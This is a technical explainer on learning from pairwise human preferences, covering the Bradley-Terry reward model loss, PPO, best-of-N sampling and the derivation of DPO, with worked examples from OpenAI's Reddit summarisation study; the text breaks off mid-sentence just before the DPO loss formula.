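# Direct Preference Optimization and Bradley-Terry reward modelling: two ways to learn from pairwise human preferences

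## Learning from comparisons: the task, the data and the two procedures

A large language model learns to write by predicting text, and with only that training it gives both good and bad answers. To make good answers more likely, developers show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train the model on many thousands of these choices. There are two main ways to do this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to score answers in line with people's choices. They usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry loss, named after a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. They then adjust the language model until its answers score well. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model.

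In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and trained agents on a reward learned from the answers. About 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, were enough to teach a simulated hopping robot to do backflips. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text, using GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It worked well for style, but for summarisation it produced what the paper called "smart copiers", models that mostly copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) followed up with larger models and much closer contact with the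 labelers. People preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from examples. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which dropped the reward model, and tested it partly on the comparisons that OpenAI had collected for the 2020 paper.

### How a language model assigns a probability to a response

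A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. Longer responses have tiny probabilities. A 40-token summary with a probability of 0.5 at every token has a probability of about one in a trillion. In practice, people therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and with ratios between two models' probabilities for the same response. The language model in training, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning.

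Developers usually give a model supervised fine-tuning before preference training. They collect prompts with good responses and train the model to give those responses a higher probability. Stiennon and colleagues used 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens written by the post's author. This teaches the model the task, but they point out that it does not distinguish inventing a fact from picking a slightly different synonym, and that it trains the model to imitate the bad examples in the data as well as the good ones.

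Training then starts from two copies of the fine-tuned model. One is the policy, which training continues to update. The other is the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which stays frozen, and training discourages the policy from drifting too far from it.

### What a preference pair looks like

One post in the Reddit data comes from a woman who dreads shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she is afraid that she will cry in the shop and offend her future mother-in-law, who is coming along. She also has trouble with her choice of bridesmaids. According to Summary A, she doubts whether to try on dresses at all and doubts that the bridal party will get things done. In Summary B, she expects to turn into "a blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. Four labelers chose A and three chose B. The researchers judged A inaccurate, because she never says that she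 has doubts about trying on dresses, and judged B accurate but missing most of the post.

A *preference pair* records one such judgement as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. If the labeler sided with the majority here, A is the chosen response and B the rejected one. Stiennon and colleagues picked this case because it was hard, but disagreement could go unrecorded anywhere in their dataset. Most comparisons went to a single labeler, so the file would hold either "A over B" or "B over A", with no sign that labelers disagreed. Labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time on the training data. On the comparisons with enough votes, taking the most common answer of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still preferred to collect more comparisons with one vote each, and released 64,832 comparisons in total.

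### Why comparisons and not scores

Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, and Ziegler and colleagues had the same experience with text in their early trials, although a mark out of ten would seem more informative. Both groups were reporting practical experience, whereas the experiments used to justify collecting comparisons mostly test which kind of label makes the better training signal.

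In one of them, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward. The program either compared two clips or reported each clip's exact total reward. On the simulated robots, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that the totals were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the rewards had been reduced to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm, Gao and colleagues used human ratings of 2,500 news summaries to train scorers either to predict the ratings or to predict which of two summaries was rated higher. The second task generally produced the better scorer. Both versions used the same ratings, so this result favours the pairwise loss but doesn't show whether people find comparing easier than rating.

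A binary comparison leaves out how strongly the labeler prefers one response to the other. The labelers of the Reddit summaries gave their answers on a nine-point scale of confidence, but the loss used only which summary they preferred.

### The objective that both methods share

The rest of the subject needs three pieces of notation. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 0.5, 1 becomes 0.73 and −1 becomes 0.27. The log-odds of a probability $p$, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, reverse the operation. (The Bradley-Terry model is the assumption that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their scores, so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning.) The KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

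$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The divergence weights each response by how often the policy produces it. It is zero when the policy and the reference policy have the same distribution over responses, and large when the policy often produces responses that are rare under the reference policy.

With a reward $r(x,y)$ for each response, the aim of training is to find the policy that maximises

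$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

that is, the expected reward minus a *KL penalty* whose weight is the coefficient $\beta$. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, presents DPO as a solution to exactly this problem with exactly the same preference data. The difference is that no separate network supplies $r$.

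Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's output close to the text the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues relied on it even more in their style experiments, where they asked people only about style and used the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use a toy model that illustrates the trade-off. It has two possible outputs, equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards of 1 and 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the reference policy has an expected reward of 0.5 and no penalty. A policy that always gives the good output has a reward of 1 and a penalty of $0.5 \times \log 2 \approx 0.35$, for a net of 0.65. The best policy lies between these two, giving the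 good output 88% of the time for a net of about 0.72. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy gives the good output more than 99.99% of the time.

The effect of a given $\beta$ is harder to predict with real models. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a target. Stiennon and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 0.05 for their main models.

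### What PPO does with it

Ordinary gradient descent cannot optimize this objective directly, because the reward depends on text that the policy generates by sampling discrete tokens one at a time, and gradients cannot pass through that sampling. Reinforcement learning instead generates responses, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The standard algorithm for this has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested on simulated robots and Atari games.

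In rough outline, each round begins with the policy generating responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished response, and the algorithm subtracts $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ from the score, which on average amounts to the KL penalty. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected reward from a partial response. The *advantage* is the reward received minus this estimate. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. After a few passes over the batch, the policy generates new responses for the next round.

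PPO also limits the size of each update. It takes the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the batch was generated, and removes any incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, for instance 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still describes PPO as using a clipped ratio and a value function. Clipping restrains the policy relative to the one that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty restrains it relative to the reference policy over the whole run.

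The reinforcement learning step takes a lot of compute. Stiennon and colleagues had to run four models of the same size (a policy, a reference policy, a reward model and a value function) over a million generated summaries. For their 6.7-billion-parameter model, this took about 320 GPU-days.

### The procedures side by side

*Best-of-N* sampling is a much simpler way to use a reward model. The reference policy writes N responses to a request, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model needs no further training. In the toy model above, best-of-3 gives the good output unless all three draws are bad, so it succeeds 87.5% of the time, almost the same as the ideal policy for $\beta = 0.5$. However, Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-N can beat a single response from the reference policy at most N/(N+1) of the time, or 80% for N = 4.

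DPO trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or a sampling loop. For each pair, the training program computes the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference policy. The loss falls as the policy increases the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference policy. Since the reference policy never changes, its log-probabilities can be computed in a single pass over the data before training, which according to Lambert halves the peak memory. Ideally, the reference policy is the model that wrote the responses in the dataset. If that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues create a substitute by fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses.

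| | Reward model + PPO | Reward model + best-of-N | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Preference pairs, reference policy, $\beta$, prompts (labels not needed) | Preference pairs, reference policy, N | Preference pairs, reference policy, $\beta$ |
| Steps | Fit the reward model; then generate, score and update, many times over | Fit the reward model; then generate N responses per request and keep the best | Minimise one loss over the pairs |
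| Text generation during training | Constant | None | None |
| Output | A new policy | The reference policy with a filter on top | A new policy |
| Cost of each answer in use | One response | N responses and N scores | One response |

In this table, fitting the Bradley-Terry loss is only the first half of a procedure. It yields a scorer, which can rank summaries but not write them, whereas DPO yields a policy. A fair comparison therefore sets DPO against a reward model plus an optimiser, and the choice of optimiser affects the result. If a PPO run performs poorly, the cause may be the reward model or the reinforcement learning, which is hard to tune. Best-of-N uses no reinforcement learning, which rules out the second cause. Rafailov and colleagues included it as a baseline for this reason, although they consider it impractical for everyday use even at moderate N.

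The two optimisers also differ in how far they move the policy from the supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at equal average reward, PPO had moved further than best-of-N, although people judged their summaries to be of similar quality. They calculated the KL divergence of best-of-N as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which Beirami and colleagues later showed to be an upper bound, so the true gap is at least as large as the one reported.

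Even with the same preference pairs, PPO can train on more prompts than basic DPO. Basic DPO uses only prompts for which someone has already compared two answers, whereas PPO can use any prompt because the reward model scores the answers. The OpenAI team drew its PPO prompts from a pool of 287,790 Reddit posts, more than twice as many as it had used for supervised fine-tuning.

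## The Bradley-Terry loss and the reward model in learning to summarise

Each procedure in the table begins with people's choices between pairs of responses, and the Bradley-Terry model is the usual way to turn such choices into scores. Ernst Zermelo published the model in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry (1952), in *Rank analysis of incomplete block designs*, arrived at it independently. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his interest to taste tests, where people judge better with only a few samples in front of them. In one example from the 1952 paper, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets.

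### From scores to probabilities

The model gives each item $i$ a positive strength $\gamma_i$, and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network whose output can be any number, so reward models use the logarithm of the strength instead. With $\gamma_i = e^{r_i}$, the formula becomes

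$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

For language models, the items are responses to a prompt and $r$ is the reward.

Suppose three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A leads B by one point, so it beats B with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, and B beats C with the same probability. A leads C by two points, so it beats C with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.881$. The odds are 2.72 to 1 that A beats B and 2.72 to 1 that B beats C. The odds that A beats C are the product of those two odds, 7.39 to 1.

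*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) sets out a 1955 argument that derives the model by requiring odds to multiply in this way along any chain of items. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the log-odds must be a difference between two scores. The requirement is strong because the odds for A against B and B against C then fix how often A beats C, even if no one has compared A with C. The main alternative replaces the logistic curve with the normal one, but Hamilton and colleagues say that the two usually give very similar fits.

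A taste test that Bradley analyses illustrates the assumption. Tasters made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product, but nobody compared the third version with the fourth. The best-fitting strengths were 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. With these strengths, the second version should win about 116 of its 140 comparisons with the first, and it won 112. The third version should beat the fourth 62% of the time, a prediction the model can make without any direct comparisons between them.

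### The loss and its gradient

To fit the model, one looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If the choices are independent of one another, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the logarithm, changing the sign and averaging gives the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

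Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $D$ the dataset and $\theta$ the reward model's parameters. Lambert calls a network trained this way the canonical reward model.

The quantity inside the logistic function is the *margin* $m$, the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The loss on a single pair is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. If response A's reward is 1 higher than response B's, the margin is 1 and the loss is 0.313 when the labeler prefers A, while the margin is −1 and the loss is 1.313 when the labeler prefers B.

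Suppose that many labelers compare A with B, and 73.1% of them choose A. The average loss is 0.693 if the reward model scores A and B equally, and 0.582 if it scores A one point higher. At a two-point margin the average loss rises to 0.665, because the wider margin adds more loss on the comparisons where B was chosen than it removes on those where A was chosen. Disagreement between labelers therefore keeps the fitted margin from growing without limit.

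The gradient of the loss on one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_w) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_l)\big]$$

A training step moves against the gradient, so it increases the chosen response's reward relative to the rejected one's. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales the step and equals the probability that the reward model currently assigns to the choice the labeler did not make.

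| Margin | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |

A pair that the model ranks wrongly by two points has 7.4 times the weight of a pair that it ranks correctly by two points, so training concentrates on the pairs the model gets wrong. Some of those pairs will be mislabelled, and they get the same heavy weight, although no pair's weight can exceed 1.

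The other factor, the bracket in the formula, also affects the size of the update. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that this factor depends on how far apart the network's internal representations of the two responses are. Reward models usually compute the reward as $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is a vector that represents the prompt and response, and $w$ and $b$ belong to the final layer. The gradient with respect to $w$ has length $\sigma(-m)$ times the distance between the two vectors. If the model gets two pairs wrong by one point each, and the vectors are 10 units apart in the first pair and 0.5 in the second, the gradients have lengths 7.3 and 0.37. A pair that the model ranks correctly by two points, with vectors 10 apart, still has a gradient of length 1.2, over three times that of the second pair.

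This could matter for near-identical responses, such as a correct program and a copy with one bug. On RewardBench, a set of preference pairs for testing reward models, Xie and colleagues found that the reasoning pairs had the closest representations and the smallest gradients. When they rescaled each pair's loss to offset the effect of this distance, reward models built on language models of two and three billion parameters improved, by over 5% on reasoning. So the claim that wrongly ranked pairs count most holds reliably only among pairs whose representations are about equally far apart.

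### Only differences within a prompt count

The loss contains rewards only as differences between two responses to the same prompt. Adding any number $c(x)$ to the rewards of all responses to prompt $x$ therefore changes nothing:

$$\big[r(x,y_w) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_l) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

Rewards of 102, 101 and 100 for A, B and C fit the data as well as 2, 1 and 0. The constant $b$ in the final layer cancels out of every margin, so the loss provides no gradient for it. Multiplying the rewards, however, changes the predicted probabilities. With rewards of 4, 2 and 0, A would beat B 88.1% of the time and C 98.2% of the time.

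For a single set of items, statisticians fix the free constant by convention. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the statistical theory, lists two common choices: making the scores sum to zero, or setting one item's score to zero. Preference data leave a free constant for every prompt, because people only compare summaries of the same post. If a summary of one post gets a reward of 3 and a summary of another gets 1, the loss provides no basis for calling the first one better. A network may still give different prompts similar baselines, since it uses the same parameters for all of them, but the loss does not enforce this.

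The constants also don't change the optimal policy. Adding $c(x)$ to the reward shifts every policy's expected reward on prompt $x$ by $c(x)$ and leaves the KL penalty unchanged.

### When a best fit exists

Data can also fail to determine the differences between scores. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) explains a condition that prevents this, which Lester Ford published in 1957. For every way of splitting the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. If the data meet this condition, a finite best fit exists and is unique apart from the added constant.

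The condition can fail in two ways. If no item in one group has been compared with any item in the other, the data can't place the groups on a common scale. If one group has won every comparison between them, raising the winners' scores together always increases the likelihood, so no finite scores maximise it.

Suppose that A won three of four comparisons with B, and B won three of four with C. The best fit separates A from B, and B from C, by log 3, or about 1.1 points, which predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time. If B had won all four comparisons with C, the fit would keep lowering C's score without limit, because increasing B's lead always reduces the loss but never brings it to zero. The loss per comparison would be 0.0067 at a lead of 5 points and 0.000045 at a lead of 10.

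Bradley thought that such cases were rare in applications, which is reasonable for taste tests with dozens of votes on each pair. They are common in language-model data. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples from the comparisons that the OpenAI team released. The 22 votes on two summaries of a post about a road trip split 11 to 11, so the best margin is zero. All 22 votes on two summaries of a post about dating a married man went the same way, so no finite margin is best. Most pairs in the dataset got only one vote, which is always unanimous, so a separate score for every summary would have no finite best fit on most of the data.

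A reward model computes every summary's score from shared parameters, so raising one summary's score changes others. Fang and colleagues describe it as a Bradley-Terry model in which one learned function of the prompt and response replaces the list of separate scores, which also lets it score responses that nobody has compared. But sharing parameters does not guarantee a finite optimum. If some setting of the network ranks every training pair correctly, each doubling of the final layer's weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss. A penalty on large values or early stopping can prevent this. Stiennon and colleagues made only one pass through their comparisons.

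### The Reddit posts and the comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues started with about 3 million Reddit posts and their authors' summaries. They removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates, kept only forums that a general reader could follow, and dropped long posts and posts on certain topics, such as suicide. They used the resulting pool of posts for reinforcement learning. For supervised fine-tuning, they also kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, so that length would have less influence on judgements of quality. About two thirds of the remaining posts concern relationships.

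Most summarisation research at the time used news articles. The team trained on Reddit posts instead, because copying works too well on news. Their labelers preferred the first three sentences of an article to its *reference summary*, the human-written summary that comes with it. Simple copying did poorly on Reddit posts.

The labelers came from a freelancing site and two labelling companies, and received paid training. Before reading a post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which helped expose ambiguous wording. They then read the post and compared the summaries. The team collected labels in large batches. After each batch, it could train a new reward model on all the labels so far, optimise new policies against it, and include summaries from those policies in the next batch.

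The 64,832 comparisons therefore mix summaries from different sources. The largest group, 12,779, compares a reference summary with one from an early supervised model, and another 11,346 compare two summaries from that model. About 8,700 compare two summaries from a single PPO policy. The researchers say they had no systematic plan for choosing which models to sample from. Even so, the final reward model's training data included labels on summaries from policies trained against earlier reward models.

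How often people agree on these comparisons suggests how well any reward model could predict the labels. On comparisons between summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points), so the two rates were about the same. Across the whole training set, agreement between labelers and researchers was estimated at 73%. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest. When researchers discussed a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time, so at least some of the disagreement came from haste or oversight rather than differences in taste.

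Cleaning these noisy labels generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones but still worth including, and leaving out the labelers who agreed least with the researchers did not help. Gooding and Mansoor later tested the effect of agreement by training four reward models, each on 2,000 of the OpenAI comparisons. The model trained on the pairs with the lowest agreement learned slowest and was clearly the least accurate. The model trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels was the most accurate, ahead of the one trained on the pairs with the highest agreement. Their explanation is that labelers agree most when one summary is obviously worse, and the model learns only superficial differences from such pairs. The training sets were small, but the result is consistent with the OpenAI team's findings.

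### Training the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues built the reward model by adding a randomly initialised linear layer with a single output, often called a scalar head, to the supervised summariser. The network processes the post followed by the summary. Reward models of this kind normally take the score from the position of the last token, where the network has processed the whole text, and ignore the outputs at earlier positions. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes this design, with the Bradley-Terry loss, as the standard recipe.

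Stiennon and colleagues print the loss as

$$\text{loss}(r_\theta) = -E_{(x,\,y_0,\,y_1,\,i)\sim D}\big[\log\big(\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_i) - r_\theta(x,y_{1-i})\big)\big)\big]$$

Each record contains a post $x$, two summaries $y_0$ and $y_1$, and a label $i$, which is the index (0 or 1) of the summary the labeler preferred. The chosen summary is $y_i$ and the rejected one is $y_{1-i}$. With those substitutions, the loss is exactly the one derived from the Bradley-Terry model.

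The paper does not mention Bradley or Terry, though, even in its reference list. Its related-work section credits the approach to the field of learning to rank, which trains search engines to order their results using explicit ratings or the links that users click. Böhm and colleagues had used the same pairwise loss, written with exponentials, on news summaries a year earlier.

Training took one pass over the comparisons, in batches of 64. The outcome depended on the random initial weights of the head and on the order of the data, so the team trained with three to ten random seeds and kept the model that did best on validation data.

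After training, the researchers shifted the rewards so that the reference summaries had an average reward of 0. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the loss, but it also does not align the baselines of different posts. For example, they report that the summaries removed by their filters scored more than 0.5 lower on average, and conclude that people would be less likely to prefer them. This appears to compare summaries of different posts. If so, their conclusion depends on the network having given those posts similar baselines, which the loss does not require.

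### What the reward model learned

The team trained seven reward models, ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, increasing the data from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons would add a little over 3 points, and moving from the smallest model to the largest would add about 11. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data came close to the accuracy of a single human labeler.

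Overall accuracy does not reveal whether a model has learned anything about content, so the team built more pointed tests. In one, labelers improved existing summaries with as few changes as possible. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time and the 1.3-billion-parameter model 79.4%, while other labelers preferred it 84.1% of the time. In another test, the altered summaries swapped the roles of the people involved, so that whoever had done something now had it done to them. The larger model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time and the smaller one 92.9%. (An appendix to the paper gives slightly higher figures for both tests.)

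These are good results on pairs that share nearly all their words. A scorer that measured only fluency or vocabulary would do badly at telling who did what to whom. One summary said that the writer no longer liked a girl. Editing it to say that he still did raised the reward by 0.64, which corresponds to a 65% chance of the edited version winning the comparison. Another summary wrongly said that someone had lost a good friend instead of a phone, and correcting it lowered the reward by the same amount.

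The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored a post's title higher than the same title repeated twice only 58.4% of the time, while the smaller model did so 84.6% of the time. The reward models also tended to favour longer summaries.

### Training the policy

The team then used PPO to train the policy on this reward minus the KL term. They initialised the value function from the reward model and kept it in a separate network from the policy. In their tests, separate networks worked clearly better than a shared one but used more memory.

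With $\beta = 0.05$, the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy had a KL divergence of 18 from the supervised model, and the 6.7-billion-parameter policy had one of 14. The KL term therefore lowered their rewards by an average of 0.9 and 0.7 points, respectively. By the team's formula, choosing the best of 512 summaries gives a divergence of only 5.2. Even with the penalty, then, the policies drifted well away from the supervised model. In experiments with an earlier reward model, further optimisation eventually made the summaries worse.

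The Bradley-Terry model can also be used to estimate roughly how the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model would compare directly with a supervised model ten times larger. In the main result, people preferred the smaller model's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, and the larger model's 43% of the time. If each system has a single score, as in chatbot rankings, these rates correspond to scores of 0.45 and −0.28 relative to the reference summaries. The smaller model should then win about 67% of direct comparisons.

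The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model did better still. In a separate evaluation, labelers gave 45% of its summaries the top mark of seven for overall quality, compared with 23% of the reference summaries and 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size. Part of the advantage came from the feedback models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the rate at which labelers preferred their summaries to the references by about five percentage points, to around 65% for the larger model.

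The reward model itself contributed to the improvement, and a test without reinforcement learning supports this. The team used best-of-N sampling to select summaries either by the learned reward or by ROUGE, a standard measure that counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner and at a much lower level of human preference.

The comparison with supervised learning is not entirely fair, because the feedback models had the benefit of thousands of hours of labelers' time, while the supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for free. A fairer test would have paid people to write good summaries for the same number of hours and fine-tuned a model on those. The researchers acknowledge this and say that such a test would have cost too much. Their result shows that comparisons and reinforcement learning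 can improve on a model trained on ordinary Reddit summaries, but not whether spending the same money on demonstrations would have worked better.

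## How the DPO loss follows from the Bradley-Terry loss

The second stage of the OpenAI team's method, maximising expected reward minus the KL penalty, has an exact solution in theory, which gives the best policy for a given reward. Rafailov and colleagues inverted this solution to find the reward for which a given policy is best, then substituted that reward into the Bradley-Terry loss.

### The best policy for a given reward

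Take a single prompt $x$, and suppose that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. The objective for this prompt is

$$
\begin{aligned}
J(\pi) &= \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\big(\log\pi(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)\Big] \\
&= -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[\log\pi(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big] \\
&= -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}
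\end{aligned}
$$

The second line takes $-\beta$ outside the sum. The third writes $r/\beta$ as the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$ and combines the three logarithms into one. The denominator is the reference probability of each response, scaled up or down according to its reward. These scaled values would make a policy if they added up to 1, but in general they add up to some other number, the *partition function*:

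$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The denominator in the objective is therefore $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y \mid x)$, and splitting the logarithm leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy, and it achieves a net value of $\beta \log Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues credit the formula for $\pi^*$ to earlier work on reinforcement learning, including a paper from 2007.

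Responses A, B and C from the earlier example have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Let the reference policy give them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let $\beta = 1$.

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Reference probability × $e^{\text{reward}}$ | 3.695 | 0.815 | 0.200 | 4.710 |
| Optimal policy | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 | 1 |

The optimal policy's expected reward minus its penalty is $\log 4.710 = 1.550$. Always answering with A gives a reward of 2 and a penalty of 0.693, for a difference of 1.307. Keeping the reference policy gives an expected reward of 1.3 and no penalty.

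$Z$ is easy to compute when there are only three possible responses. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{188}$ possible responses of 40 tokens, and $Z$ is a sum over all of them. Even estimating $Z$ takes a lot of computation, so the formula is of little direct use for generating text. Two-stage RLHF instead uses reinforcement learning to approximate $\pi^*$.

### From the policy back to the reward

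Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

For response A, $\log(0.784/0.5)$ is 0.450, and adding 1.550 gives back the reward of 2.

The partition function is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Grouping the remaining terms by model gives

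$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ is the logistic function of this difference, and computing it doesn't require a sum over all responses. In the example, $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is 0.450 for A, −0.550 for B and −1.550 for C. A's value is exactly 1 higher than B's and exactly 2 higher than C's, so the two policies are enough to recover the preference probabilities of 73.1% and 88.1%.

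Nobody has $\pi^*$ at the start of training, of course. The last step is to put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in its place and adjust $\theta$ until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. This amounts to fitting a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

This is the *implicit reward*. It is positive for responses that the policy produces more often than the reference policy does, and negative for those it produces less often.

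The substitution is valid even for an untrained policy, which isn't optimal for the reward that people have in mind, because every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. With $r = \hat r_\theta$, the product $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ is $\pi_\theta$, which already adds up to 1, so $Z = 1$ and $\pi^* = \pi_\theta$. DPO therefore needs no second stage, because once training has found the implicit reward that best explains the choices, the trained policy already maximises that reward minus the KL penalty.

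### The two losses side by side

The loss for an explicit reward model, with the usual linear output layer, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad r_\theta(x,y) = w\cdot h_\theta(x,y) + b$$

and the DPO loss is

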